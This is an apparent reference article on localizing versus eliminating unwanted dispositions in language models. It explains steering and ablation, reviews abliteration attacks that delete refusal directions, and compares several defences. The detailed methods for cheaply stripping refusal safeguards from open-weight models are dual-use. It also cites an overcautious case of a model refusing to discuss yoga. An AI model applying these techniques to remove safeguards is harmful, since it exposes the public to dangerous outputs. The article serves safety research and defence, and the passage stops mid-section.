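# Localizing an unwanted disposition in an AI model compared with eliminating it

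## What is the difference between localizing an unwanted disposition and eliminating it?

Localization and elimination are two AI safety approaches to capabilities or inclinations that developers don't want a language model to have. Eliminating such a disposition means preventing the model from acquiring it, or removing it so thoroughly that the model would have to relearn it from scratch. Localizing it means leaving it in the model but confining it to a small, known part, where people can monitor it, weaken it or remove it.

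Some of the virology knowledge that helps a vaccine researcher would also help someone building a weapon. A developer could remove virology from the training text, or train the model so that its virology knowledge sits in a removable part and switch that part on only for hospitals. Either model would give a member of the public the same poor answer about viruses, but the second still contains the knowledge, and hospitals can use it.

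### What a model consists of

A language model is a large network of simple units that predicts text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Its *weights* are the numbers that set how strongly one unit acts on another. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) explains that training adjusts the weights when the network makes mistakes. After training, the weights stay fixed until someone changes them. For practical purposes, the file of weights is the model, and anyone with a copy and enough computing power can run it.

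*Activations* are the numbers the network computes while processing an input, and they are gone afterwards. An intervention on activations therefore does not change the weights, and it lasts only as long as somebody keeps applying it.

Most leading models are transformers, which pass text through a stack of layers. Each token has a vector, a long list of numbers called the *residual stream*, that passes through these layers. Every component reads from this vector, computes something and adds its result back in. *Language Models Are Capable of Metacognitive Monitoring and Control* (2025) describes the residual stream as a "shared communication channel". Because components add their results, one can add a certain amount along some fixed vector, and a later component can read that amount. A *direction* is such a fixed vector, a line in activation space along which some property, such as toxicity,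 increases or decreases.

Developers train models in two broad stages. *Pretraining* gives the network most of its knowledge by training it on enormous amounts of text for weeks or months. Bengio and colleagues report that this takes tens or hundreds of thousands of specialized chips. *Fine-tuning* continues the training on far smaller sets of examples, for instance to make the model good at radiology or to teach it to answer politely and decline dangerous requests. The difference in computation between the stages matters throughout this subject because a brief fine-tuning run may be enough to restore a disposition that took a pretraining run to create.

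### Capabilities and tendencies

A "disposition" can be either a capability or a tendency. A *capability* is something a model knows or can do. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026) defines it informally as the ability to perform a particular type of task. A *tendency*, which many papers call a propensity, is something the model is inclined to do, such as flatter, insult, take risks or refuse.

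Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026) express the difference mathematically in *Capabilities Ain't All You Need*. Psychologists have long modelled the chance of success on a test item as σ(a(θ − b)), where θ is the test-taker's ability, b is the item's difficulty, a is the sharpness of the transition and σ is an S-shaped curve from 0 to 1. In this model, more ability never lowers the chance of success. For a tendency, the paper multiplies two such curves, one that rises past a lower limit and one that falls past an upper limit, giving a hill-shaped curve. Suppose a system must choose between $10 for certain, an even chance of $30 and a one-in-a-hundred chance of $500. The even chance of $30 is worth most on average. An overcautious system takes the $10 and falls on the low side of the hill, while a reckless one goes for the $500 and falls on the high side, so both choose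 wrongly.

A developer who wants the public to have no access to weapons-related virology will want to eliminate that knowledge from the model entirely. But a model with no caution at all is as badly adjusted as one so cautious that it refuses to discuss yoga, so it may be better to localize a disposition like caution and adjust its strength than to eliminate it.

Harm usually requires both a dangerous capability and a propensity to use it, so *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) asks testers to assess the capability and then the propensity. A developer can work on either. Training a model to refuse targets the propensity and, as Roland and colleagues point out, leaves the underlying capability intact.

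### Suppression is a third thing

A disposition is *suppressed* when it vanishes from a model's behaviour but its basis remains in the weights. Suppression is easy to mistake for elimination, and much of the literature on *unlearning*, which is further training meant to remove specified knowledge from a finished model, is about distinguishing the two. *SoK* (2025), a review of that literature, sorts methods by whether they are intended to remove knowledge or only to keep it from coming out. It calls the second aim the pragmatic one, since thorough removal may require modifying all of the weights and may damage the rest of the model. *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026) adds an intermediate level, where the knowledge is weaker inside the model but not gone. Its highest level, "true forgetting", requires a model that behaves like one trained from scratch without the data, which the survey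 considers an open challenge for large models.

Localization concerns where a disposition sits in a model, not how much of it has been removed, so a localized disposition may still be fully functional. Localization becomes relevant to elimination when a developer deletes the part of the model where the disposition sits. If everything the disposition depended on was there, the deletion comes close to elimination. If usable remnants lie elsewhere in the weights, the deletion amounts to suppression, and the developer may well believe the disposition has been eliminated.

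### Finding a direction, and what it costs to use one

The usual way to estimate a direction is to subtract one average from another. For toxicity, a researcher collects a set of toxic texts and a set of civil ones, runs the model over both, records the activation vector at the same layer each time, and averages within each set:

r = (mean activation on toxic texts) − (mean activation on civil texts)

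If the two sets match in topic, length and style, those features largely cancel in the subtraction and the toxicity remains. If the toxic texts are also shorter, r will partly be a direction for shortness. Dividing r by its length scales it to length 1. The dot product h · r, computed by multiplying the two vectors coordinate by coordinate and adding the results, then measures how much of the property an activation h contains.

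Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, estimated a direction for refusal this way in 13 chat models, and found that it largely governed whether they refused. Their paper also sets out the two standard operations on a direction. *Steering* adds a chosen amount a of it, with a negative a weakening the property:

h′ = h + a r

*Ablation* deletes whatever amount is there:

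h′ = h − (h · r) r

Steering by a fixed amount applies the same push to every input, whether or not the property is present, so it can overshoot. Ablation removes however much of the property is present and leaves inputs without it unchanged. Neither method requires retraining. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (Braun, 2025) reviews evidence that the effect of steering varies from one input to the next, sometimes going in the wrong direction, and that strong steering degrades the text.

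Two dimensions are enough to see one source of such damage. Let h = (5, 0), and let the toxicity direction be r = (0.8, 0.6), which has length 1. The reading along r is 5 × 0.8 + 0 × 0.6 = 4. Ablation subtracts 4r = (3.2, 2.4) and leaves

h′ = (1.8, −2.4)

The reading along r is now 1.8 × 0.8 − 2.4 × 0.6 = 0, as intended. But if the model also uses the direction (1, 0) for slang, that reading has fallen from 5 to 1.8, so removing the toxicity also removed nearly two thirds of the slang signal. If the model uses (−0.6, 0.8), which is perpendicular to r, for the past tense, that reading is still −3.

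For any other unit direction v, ablation changes the reading by −(h · r)(v · r). In other words, the reading falls by the amount of the property that was present times the overlap between the two directions. Slang overlapped with toxicity by 0.8, so its reading fell by 4 × 0.8 = 3.2, while the reading for past tense stayed the same because its overlap was zero.

This overlap is called *entanglement*. Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, define the entanglement of a property as the largest absolute value of v · w between its own unit direction v and the direction w of any other property. They use the absolute value because properties that point in exactly opposite directions are as entangled as those that point in the same direction. When a model packs N directions into M dimensions, with N larger than M, some entanglement is unavoidable, and the worst among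 them cannot fall below √((N − M) / ((N − 1)M)). For the three directions in the toy example, that floor is 0.5. Real models have thousands of dimensions, but they probably represent many more properties than that, so their directions can't all be free of entanglement at once. A model can make some directions less entangled by letting others become more so.

### How a disposition comes to be localized

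Researchers sometimes find that a disposition is already localized after training. Arditi and colleagues found that refusal had its own direction in the 13 chat models, though nobody who trained the models had set out to give it one. Localization found this way takes no extra work to produce, but researchers can't be sure that the whole disposition lies where they looked.

Training data can also encourage localization. Li and colleagues trained toy transformers with a four-dimensional residual stream on twelve artificial features, some rarer than others. As they raised the share of data for the rare features, the entanglement of those features fell sharply, towards the average for the others. This suggests that a developer who wants toxicity to be easy to remove might do well to train on *more* of it, an idea the paper goes on to pursue in a real language model. This is a loose form of localization,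 since it gives an operator a cleaner direction to steer along but does not confine toxicity to particular weights.

The strictest form of localization is built in by design. In *Beyond Data Filtering*, Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) set aside certain weights before training begins. Text labelled as belonging to the unwanted subject may update only those weights. Text labelled as harmless passes through the model with those weights switched off, so the rest of the network learns to work without them. Unlabelled text trains all the weights as usual. When training ends, the developer sets the reserved weights to zero. Roland and colleagues do something similar with add-on modules, one per subject, and found that a module can also be partly active. Scaling its contribution from zero to one restored the capability to its ordinary level while general performance stayed the same.

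Here the developer knows in advance where the subject is stored, which is an advantage over searching for it later. Some knowledge of the subject may still end up in the rest of the network, and Roland and colleagues concede that when a dangerous capability overlaps heavily with a useful one, it may be impossible to separate them cleanly by any method.

### What sits in the small place

The examples so far have mostly involved localizing harms, such as toxic language or dangerous knowledge, but safeguards such as refusal can be localized and removed in the same way. Subtracting a direction for toxicity makes a model more civil, while the same operation on a direction for refusal makes it comply with requests it should decline. A developer would therefore want harms to be concentrated in one place that is easy to find, and safeguards to be spread so widely that no single edit removes them.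 Nothing guarantees that training will produce this arrangement.

If an operator can reduce a model's toxicity by steering along a direction, someone else could reverse the sign and increase the toxicity, as long as that direction remains in the model. Localizing a harmful disposition therefore helps only if the person controlling it wants less of it, or if someone removes it before anyone else gets access.

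### Who can touch the model

The *operator*, usually the company that developed the model, runs it on its own machines. The operator can read activations, steer, remove modules, filter inputs and outputs, and take the model offline. An *ordinary user* can only send and receive text. A *fine-tuning customer* never sees the weights but submits examples, and the operator trains a version of the model on them for that customer. This gives the customer more power than it might seem. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) notes that several published demonstrations of tampering went through fine-tuning services.

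*Anyone who holds the weights* can do everything the operator can, with no one watching, and can discard the operator's filters at once. For an open-weight model, whose weights are publicly available for download, that can be anybody. The operator also cannot take the model back. Casper and colleagues contrast two OpenAI releases. When an April 2025 update made GPT-4o excessively flattering, the company reverted to the earlier version, but it has no way to recall gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model with more than three million downloads a month. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) notes that the largest models need so much computing power to run and fine-tune that the risk of deliberate misuse comes mainly from well-resourced actors. But a downstream developer can also wear away safeguards unintentionally by fine-tuning on ordinary data.

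*LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* matches its ladder to these levels of access. Suppression holds against outsiders who can only send prompts, and only under standard conditions. Weakening the knowledge makes recovery harder for someone with partial access. Only true forgetting holds against a person with the weights. With localization, a removable module is a good control while it stays on the operator's machines. If the operator publishes the weights with the module inside, every downloader controls it. If the operator deletes the module first, as Roland and colleagues suggest for open releases, downloaders get whatever the rest of the network retained, which may be very little.

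### The relearning test

Trying and failing to provoke a disposition provides very little evidence that it has been eliminated. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* acknowledges that current tests cannot rule out a given harmful capability, and Jang and Lee (2026), in *Suppression or Deletion*, argue that measures based on a model's outputs cannot distinguish deleted information from suppressed information.

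Testing a model on more prompts would not show whether an unwanted disposition has been eliminated, because very different sets of weights can produce the same outputs. One set may need much more training than another before the disposition appears. Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) built such a case in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*. They trained a model that had a skill to imitate an "oracle", a model that had never learned the skill, until the outputs of the two were nearly indistinguishable. The imitator still regained the skill much faster than the oracle acquired it.

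The working measure of elimination is the *relearning test*. Testers fine-tune the treated model and a model that never had the disposition on examples of it, then compare how fast they learn it. If the treated model learns no faster, the disposition was gone. Learning much faster means that something was left, and the size of the lead roughly indicates how much. The expensive part is pretraining the separate comparison model, which is feasible in small experiments but prohibitive for the largest models.

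If the disposition returns quickly, it was not eliminated, but a slow return may only mean that the testers chose a weak attack. Lee and colleagues therefore ran several attacks and used the result of the most successful one. Casper and colleagues warn that defences that withstand one kind of tampering often fail against another.

A model that passes the test could still acquire the disposition later, because the standard is a model that never had it, and such a model can learn. Roland and colleagues expect even models trained on filtered data to partly recover what was filtered out, given enough examples and computing power, and Casper and colleagues estimate that thousands of steps of fine-tuning may take minutes and cost tens of dollars. How well elimination protects a model therefore depends on how hard the disposition was to learn. Learning a scientific field takes a great deal of text,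 while learning rudeness probably takes very little. That may be part of the reason why, in the research so far, Casper and colleagues see durable protection from keeping whole scientific domains out of the training data but not from keeping out toxic text.

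## Is refusal carried by a single direction, and does spreading it out protect it?

Refusal is probably the clearest known case of a localized disposition, and it is a safeguard. Arditi and colleagues studied 13 chat models from five families, which ranged from 1.8 billion to 72 billion weights and covered two kinds of safety training. If a single direction governs refusal in each model, deleting it should stop the model from refusing harmful requests, and adding it should make the model refuse harmless ones.

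Without intervention, the models refused nearly all of 100 harmful instructions, and ablating the direction made them comply. In Llama-3 8B, a model from Meta, the share of answers containing a stock refusal phrase such as "I'm sorry" fell from 95% to 1%. A separate classifier judged 97% of answers safe before the ablation and 15% after it. The 1% and 15% figures differ partly because an answer can be harmless without being a refusal. For example, when asked for irrefutable evidence that the Earth is flat, one edited model offered to help and then explained that the Earth is round. Adding the direction had the opposite effect. Gemma 7B, a Google model, declined to list the physical benefits of yoga on the grounds that yoga could be dangerous.

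The edit did little other damage. Ablation can be built permanently into a model's weights, and models edited this way lost less than one percent on average on general tests. Llama-3 70B went from 79.9 to 79.8 on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, and from 91.2 to 90.8 on GSM8K, which tests school arithmetic. Alibaba's Qwen 7B was the worst case, falling from 48.1 to 41.8 on GSM8K.

The only consistent loss was on TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats popular misconceptions. All 13 models lost between 1.0 and 5.9 points. When asked why the government lies about UFOs being alien ships, the original Llama-3 8B disputed the premise, but the edited copy suggested motives for the cover-up. The direction may therefore carry some wariness of dubious premises as well as refusal, which would be a mild case of entanglement.

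Permanently editing a 70-billion-weight model cost less than $5 in computing, so anyone who has the weights can afford to do it. Practitioners call this kind of edit *abliteration*.

One result in the same paper fits the single-direction account less well. Without a system prompt (standing instructions that precede a conversation), the edited Llama-2 7B complied with 79.9% of 159 harmful requests from another benchmark. With its default system prompt, which tells it to avoid harmful content, it complied with only 22.6%. For Llama-2 70B the figures were 62.9% and 4.4%. The edited Qwen models complied with roughly three quarters or more in both conditions. Evidently, something other than the deleted direction could still produce refusals in Llama-2 when a written instruction called for them, which suggests that refusal has more than one source. This doesn't protect against someone who has the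 weights, because they can leave the instruction out.

### Many directions that work like one

Wollschläger and colleagues (2025) challenged the single-direction account. According to Young's *Is Abliteration Getting Harder?* (2026), they found refusal directions by training them, whereas Arditi and colleagues had subtracted averages, and they found *cones* of several dimensions. A cone is the set of all directions made by adding a few basic directions together in non-negative amounts. If refusal occupies a cone, a single direction through its middle may have a large effect without accounting for all of refusal.

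They also found that intervening on one of two perpendicular directions can still affect the other. Ablating one direction leaves the reading along the other unchanged at the point of the edit, but later layers compute new values from the edited ones, so the reading along the other direction can change there.

Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026), in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, asked whether different kinds of refusal have different directions. They assembled 11 sets of prompts that models decline, rightly or wrongly, and estimated a direction from each set in three models of 7 to 9 billion weights. Some prompts asked for hate speech or help with crimes. Others were too incomplete to answer, called for abilities the model lacks, or treated it as human. In Gemma-2 9B, the typical overlap between two directions was 0.4 to 0.6, where identical directions would score 1,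 and several pairs were close to perpendicular. The directions for dangerous or offensive requests were more similar to one another than to the directions for unanswerable requests.

Yet adding almost any of these directions had nearly the same effect. The unmodified model refused half of the test prompts and answered the other half, so refusal started at 50%. In Gemma-2 9B, each of the 11 directions raised refusal to at least 92% on the prompts the model should decline and to at least 93% on the harmless ones. Any two directions will look alike when refusal is near 100%, so the similar trade-off they showed at lower strengths is stronger evidence. One exception was the direction for incomplete requests, which left refusal in Qwen 7B about where it had started, at 50% and 47% on the two kinds of prompt.

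The manner of refusing varied with the direction. The direction from prompts that treated the model as a person produced reminders that the model was not human, the one from incomplete requests produced short expressions of confusion, and some of the others produced moral judgments or professional disclaimers.

The directions differed more under ablation. In Gemma-2 9B, no direction estimated from a single category reversed more than 14.1% of refusals, while one estimated from a mixture of all 11 reversed 81.1%. In Llama-3 8B, the best single category reached 39.1% and the mixture 69.5%. These results conflict less with the original finding than they appear to. Arditi and colleagues drew their harmful examples from several collections covering many kinds of harm, so their "single direction" was probably already a blend.

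Joad and colleagues studied what makes up the refusal directions using sparse autoencoders, networks that break an activation into a small number of active features, many of which a person can interpret. They found a core of features common to all the kinds of refusal, and many others specific to one or two kinds, such as legal disclaimers. Two directions can therefore differ because they mix the features in different proportions, but still have the same main effect because both contain the core.

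### Recognizing harm and declining it

A model could recognize that a request is harmful without refusing it. Zhao and colleagues (2025) found that models represent harmfulness and refusal separately, and that researchers can change one without changing the other. Rodríguez, Garofalo and colleagues (2026), describing this work in *Tool Mediation Alters Refusal Mechanisms in Large Language Models*, add that the refusal direction mainly reflects surface signals of refusing and carries little information about how harmful the model considers a request.

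The original method of subtracting averages cannot separate harmfulness from refusal in a chat model that refuses almost every harmful request, because the harmful and harmless prompts differ in both. Arditi and colleagues acknowledge that their direction might represent "harm" or "danger". They also found that it was already active on harmful prompts in base models, which have had no refusal training and do not refuse. Safety training therefore seems to have connected refusal to an existing signal.

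Rodríguez and colleagues made a cleaner comparison by contrasting harmful requests that a model refused with harmful requests that it carried out to estimate refusal, and estimating harmfulness separately. Wherever they had enough examples to estimate both, the two directions were close, with a similarity between 0.76 and 0.97 of the maximum that the noise in the data allowed. An edit aimed at one will therefore usually disturb the other. This doesn't refute Zhao and colleagues, since two directions can be close without being the same.

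Their main experiment shows that the two can diverge without any edit. They gave eight open-weight models the same harmful requests in two settings, one where the model replied in ordinary text and one where it could act by calling software tools. Every model refused less often in the tool setting, by between 15.5 and 84.4 percentage points. Llama-3.1 8B refused 94.1% of the requests in conversation and 9.6% when told to use the tools. Gemma-4 12B, which changed least, went from 93.5% to 78.0%. Showing the models the tools but instructing them to answer in prose produced between 35% and 88% of the drop.

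The models still registered harm in the tool setting. A harm direction estimated from conversations scored a harmful request above a harmless one between 76% and 91% of the time, depending on the model. But at the same harm score, models were less likely to refuse when they had tools, especially when the score was low. Their tool refusals were also easier to break. An automated search for text that defeats refusal worked against Llama-3.1 70B on every tool request tested and on none of the matching conversational ones.

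The two settings differed in wording and in how the researchers scored compliance, so some of the gap may come from these differences. But a fall from 94.1% to 9.6% is hard to explain that way. Developers who measure a model's protection in a chat window may therefore not have the same protection once the model can act.

### Refusal in written reasoning

Some models write out a chain of reasoning before they answer, and later parts of the answer depend on that text as well as on the activations. In *Beyond a Single Direction*, Yang, Meier and colleagues (2026) tested whether the text carries part of the refusal. They gave 100 harmful instructions to one such model, an 8-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1, and it refused them all. They then steered it away from refusal under several conditions.

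| Steering away from refusal | Written reasoning | Harmful requests answered |
|---|---|---|
| No | Original | 0% |
| Yes | Original, held fixed | 39% |
| Yes | None | 70% |
| Yes | Written afresh under steering | 94% |
| No | Reused from a steered run | 48% |

The original reasoning counteracted the steering, since compliance under steering rose from 39% to 70% when that reasoning was absent. Reasoning from a steered run produced 48% compliance even without steering. So the reasoning text also carries refusal, at least in this model.

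Yang and colleagues conclude that this makes reasoning models more robust to interventions on activations alone. Their 94% figure makes that conclusion less reassuring, because the written reasoning counteracted steering only while the researchers held it fixed. When the model wrote its reasoning under steering, the reasoning shifted too, and steering worked about as well as it does in an ordinary chat model. The researchers also did not test which steps of the reasoning mattered.

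### Which of these findings conflict

Most of these findings are compatible with the 2024 result if it is read as a claim about control. A single direction can be enough to switch refusal off even if refusal has many components, just as one valve can stop the water in a house with many taps. That is consistent with refusal having several categories, depending partly on written reasoning and having a different threshold in tool use. But these findings rule out the stronger reading, that refusal consists only of this direction. The system-prompt result for Llama-2 had already made that reading doubtful.

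Researchers disagree about whether the several directions are separate mechanisms. Wollschläger and colleagues describe independent ones, while Joad and colleagues found directions that differ in geometry but act as a single control. One team obtained its directions by training and the other by averaging, and they may have studied different parts of the model. Young adds that even if refusal has many dimensions, removing it may not require attacking all of them.

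Ordinary chat models mostly don't develop many independent mechanisms for refusal. A developer who wants refusal dispersed, so that cutting one mechanism leaves the others working, has to train for it or build it in.

### Teaching a model to refuse at greater length

Abu Shairah, Hammoud and colleagues (2025), in *An Embarrassingly Simple Defense Against LLM Abliteration Attacks*, suspected that refusal is easy to isolate because chat models tend to open their refusals with the same few words, whatever the request. They wrote a training set of longer refusals, each with a neutral overview of the topic, an explicit refusal and an ethical explanation. They fine-tuned three small models on 4,289 of these, mixed with 5,711 ordinary helpful answers to keep the models useful, and then ablated the refusal direction.

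| Model | Refusal before and after ablation, original | Refusal before and after ablation, retrained | Coherent answers after ablation, retrained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 7B | 100.0% → 20.7% | 100.0% → 92.7% | 89.1% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 93.1% → 15.1% | 100.0% → 90.9% | 98.7% |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 93.8% → 13.6% | 100.0% → 96.7% | 96.2% |

Ablation lowered refusal by 78 to 80 points in the original models and by at most 9 in the retrained ones. Retraining itself lowered MMLU scores by only 0.6 to 1.3 points, and the models remained fully coherent. After ablation, the retrained Llama-2's MMLU score fell from 46.4 to 41.8, and some of its answers stopped making sense.

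Entanglement makes it harder for a developer to remove a harmful tendency without hurting the rest of the model, but it also helps protect a safeguard, because anyone who removes the safeguard also damages the capabilities they wanted to keep. Measurements of the models' internal states fit this explanation. In the smallest model, ablation reduced the distance between the average activations for harmful and harmless prompts by 37.8% before retraining and by 13.4% after it.

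There are two reasons for caution. First, the judge labelled answers as safe or unsafe, so it might have counted incoherent answers as refusals, although this could account for only part of the result because coherence was 89% or more. Second, Abu Shairah and colleagues tested the retrained models only against the ablation of a single direction, the attack they had designed the training to resist.

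### Hiding the signal from whoever looks for it

An attacker has to find the refusal direction before deleting it. Three defences published in the second half of 2026 are designed to make it hard to find.

#### Refusal aliases

Truong (2026), in *Abliteration Mitigation via Refusal Aliases*, edits the weights so that the usual refusal signal no longer appears in the residual stream. Components that would have written it write a random substitute, an *alias*, and Truong adjusts the components that read the stream so that they respond to the alias as they did to the original signal. The method needs no further training, but developers have to apply it before they first release the weights, because anyone with a copy of the original model can edit that copy instead.

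Truong scores refusal on a scale where higher values mean a stronger leaning towards refusal. After ablation, Llama-3 8B scored 5.69 without the defence and 7.85 with it. The defence raised Gemma-2 9B's score after ablation from −16.01 to −1.31, still far below the intact model's 7.12. It lowered Llama's MMLU score by only about a third of a point, but cut Gemma's arithmetic accuracy from 56.2% to 33.6%.

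#### Decoy directions

*Decoy Direction Optimization* (Muhamed, Diab and Smith, 2026) leaves the real refusal signal in place and adds a stronger decoy signal. It repurposes a few neurons that normally contribute little to produce a large signal, perpendicular to the refusal direction, whenever the refusal signal is present. An attacker who looks for the refusal direction by subtracting average activations then mostly finds the decoy.

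If refusal contributes 3 units to the difference between the two averages, and the decoy adds 30 units at right angles to it, the estimated direction overlaps the refusal direction by 3 / √(3² + 30²), or about 0.1. Muhamed and colleagues prove more generally that the overlap cannot exceed the refusal signal in the attacker's comparison divided by the strength of the weakest direction the attacker selects.

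Ablation can still remove refusal when the overlap is small. It lowers the refusal reading by the overlap times the amount of the deleted direction that was present, and the decoy makes that amount large. In this example the loss is about 0.1 × 30, or 3 units, which is the whole refusal signal at that point in the network. A decoy therefore has to do more than dominate an average, and the experiments are consistent with this. Random perpendicular decoys reduced the success of ablation against Llama-3 8B only from 85.1% to 72.3%, while decoys optimized against a simulated attack reduced it to 1.8%.

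Attacks succeeded less than 10% of the time in all six model families tested. An optimization run took about two minutes on one processor and used 30 to 450 times less computing than the defences that require fine-tuning. Llama-3 8B scored 1.3 points lower on MMLU, conversed somewhat less well, and became slightly more likely to refuse harmless requests that sounded harmful.

The defence did worse against other attacks. When the attacker adapted to it over as many as eight rounds, the success rate reached 65%. The best fine-tuned defence in the same test reached 58%, so it shares this weakness. An automated weight-editing tool succeeded against decoys 18% of the time, compared with 88.7% against the undefended model and 1.3% against the best fine-tuned defence. Decoys only modestly reduced the success rate of attacks that work through the meaning of a prompt, from 55.1% to 37.5%. Muhamed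 and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning may entangle refusal with many weights at once, while a decoy is a compact edit that an attacker can find and target, like the refusal direction it protects.

The paper excludes attackers who fine-tune the model or have the original weights. The reason given is that public editing tools, which need no training, are the most accessible way to remove refusal, and that thousands of models altered with them are already online.

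#### Inseparability training

Brugere, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *INSEP*, try to remove the contrast from which the attacker estimates a direction. They project the activations for harmful and harmless requests onto the estimated refusal direction and measure how far apart the two groups lie:

separability = (difference between the two averages)² / (sum of the two variances)

If the averages are 5 and 1 and each variance is 1, separability is 16 / 2 = 8. If training moves the averages to 3.2 and 2.8 with the same variances, separability falls to 0.08. Shrinking all the activations would not lower it, because the top and bottom of the fraction would shrink by the same factor. The training lowers separability while rewarding the model for giving the same refusals and the same helpful answers as before. If it succeeds, the model must still be distinguishing harmful requests from harmless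 ones, but in a way that deleting this one direction does not affect.

The same paper compares seven defences against five attacks on eight models of 1 to 14 billion weights, the broadest comparison of these defences so far. Four of the attacks edit the weights, and the fifth forces the model to begin its answer with agreement. A model may give few harmful answers because it refuses well, or because it no longer answers anything well. The overall score therefore multiplies one minus the harm score by the worst of three measures of response quality and by the share of MMLU performance retained. A model that never gave harmful answers but made sense only half the time would score at most 0.5.

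Inseparability training averaged 0.799 on this score, against 0.469 for undefended models and 0.563 for the runner-up, a defence that reroutes harmful representations. On Qwen2.5 7B, it reduced the harm score from 0.801 to 0.052 under standard ablation and from 0.847 to 0.171 under the automated weight-editing tool. The model did no worse on MMLU but refused slightly more harmless requests. The method scored lowest on Mistral 7B, at 0.629. The strongest of the five attacks lowered its overall score by 7% relative to the average attack, compared with an average reduction of 36%.

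Refusal aliases did badly in this comparison, averaging 0.378 over the seven models with scores. This was below the undefended average, though they beat the undefended model on three of the seven. They often kept harm low by breaking the model. On Gemma-2 2B the harm score was 0.007, but only 17% of answers addressed the question. When one defended model was asked how to make a replica of a document for a prank, it produced a heading, a document number and the start of another heading in garbled German.

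Every other defence also left at least one of the eight models with a worse overall score than no defence. One of these, ReFAT, trains a model to keep refusing after its refusal direction has been removed. In the tests by Muhamed and colleagues, standard ablation succeeded 4.4% of the time against Llama-3 8B with this defence but 57.6% of the time against Mistral 7B, so a developer cannot assume that a defence that works on one model will work on another.

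Brugere and colleagues designed both inseparability training and the benchmark it won. They trained it to resist the forced-agreement attack, but no competing defence had been trained that way. Most of the attacks also estimated the refusal direction from prompts that largely overlapped those used in the training. Brugere and colleagues did not test fine-tuning or an attacker who optimizes a new direction on the defended model, and decoy directions appeared too late to be included. It is therefore too early to say which of the two newest defences, inseparability training or decoy directions, is better. Brugere and colleagues say their method makes a direction harder to find but does not make removal impossible.

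### Are newer models harder to edit?

If developers were already dispersing refusal, deliberately or not, removing it should get harder with each release. Young compared five pairs of older and newer models, two from the Qwen family and one each from Gemma, OLMo and Mistral Small. He applied three or four direction-based methods, and one that optimizes the weights without estimating a direction, with the same nominal search budget throughout. An automatic judge then counted how many of 972 harmful prompts each edited model still refused.

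Removal was not uniformly harder in newer models. After the direction-based methods, the newer models refused anywhere from 1 percentage point less to 37 points more than the older ones. After the optimization method, the range was 26 points less to 34 points more. Each verdict on the optimization method rests on a single run per model, and some verdicts changed with the limits on the edit or with how Young estimated the variation between runs. The results give no reason to expect new releases to gradually fix the problem without deliberate effort.

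### Why concentration is a weakness here

A compact refusal mechanism has some use for an operator who runs the model privately. The operator can use the direction to tell whether the model is about to refuse, and outsiders cannot delete it. But Arditi and colleagues found that adding a particular nonsense string to harmful requests suppressed the direction in one small Qwen model, so someone who could only send text could still achieve part of what ablation does.

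Spreading refusal out makes ablation less effective or more damaging to the model, and on present evidence this is worth doing before a release. But attackers have the advantage once the weights are public, because they can keep trying new methods against the same weights, while the developer has to choose a defence before publishing. However, a model that has stopped refusing isn't necessarily competent at what it agrees to do.

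## Does safety fine-tuning remove harmful tendencies or only cover them?

If deleting one direction makes a chat model comply with most harmful requests, its safety training probably left the harmful tendencies in place. Researchers have checked this by comparing models' internals before and after the training.

### How preference training made GPT-2 less toxic

Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*, studied GPT2-medium, a small early OpenAI model. It has 24 layers, each with a block of 4,096 neurons. Every neuron has a *key*, a vector that determines what it responds to, and a *value*, the vector it writes into the residual stream when it responds. For an activation x, the block adds

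Σ σ(x · kᵢ) vᵢ

where kᵢ and vᵢ are the key and value of neuron i, and σ is a function that stays near zero for negative inputs and rises for positive ones. A neuron whose value favours swear words therefore makes the model swear only when x points far enough along its key.

To find such neurons, the researchers trained a simple classifier that recognized toxic comments from the model's activations with 94% accuracy. They then looked for neurons whose values pointed in nearly the same direction as the classifier. Some promoted obscenities, and others words like "arrogant" and "hypocritical". Subtracting the value of one of these neurons from the final activations lowered the average toxicity of the model's output on 1,199 provocative prompts from 0.453 to 0.305, on a scale from 0 to 1.

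The safety training was direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of continuations to make the preferred one, here the civil one, more likely and the other less likely. Toxicity fell to 0.208, but the toxic neurons and the rest of the weights barely changed.

The activations reaching those neurons had changed because tiny adjustments to many earlier neurons added up to a consistent shift in the residual stream, away from the toxic keys. Suppose x has a value of 1.5 along a toxic key on some insulting prompt. If 100 earlier neurons each contribute an extra −0.02, that value drops to −0.5 and the toxic neuron barely activates, although its key and value vectors are unchanged.

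Lee and colleagues tested this explanation by making seven of the toxic neurons easier to activate, in a model with about 98,000 neurons. Toxicity rose to 0.458, slightly above its level before DPO, and the model predicted ordinary text as well as it had after DPO. DPO had therefore suppressed toxicity without eliminating it.

This model's safeguard failed even though the harm was concentrated in a few neurons and the safeguard was spread across the network, which ought to favour a developer. It failed because its effect could be undone without changing the safeguard itself. Localizing the harm would have helped the developer only if they had used it to remove the toxic neurons, which Lee and colleagues suggest as a direction for more robust training.

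Jain and colleagues (2023) had earlier fine-tuned models on artificial tasks and also found that the older capabilities survived. But their models learned thin "wrappers" in the late layers, which adapted those capabilities to each new task. Lee and colleagues suspect that their own results differ because DPO penalises straying far from the original model, which favours many small changes. Ordinary fine-tuning usually has no such penalty and can make a few large ones.

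### How easily the cover comes off

GPT2-medium is far simpler than a modern chat model, but later work found that safety in chat models also depends on a small part of the network. Wei and colleagues (2024) found that about 3% of a model's parameters were critical to safety. The share was about 2.5% when measured by rank, the number of simple patterns that add up to a weight matrix.

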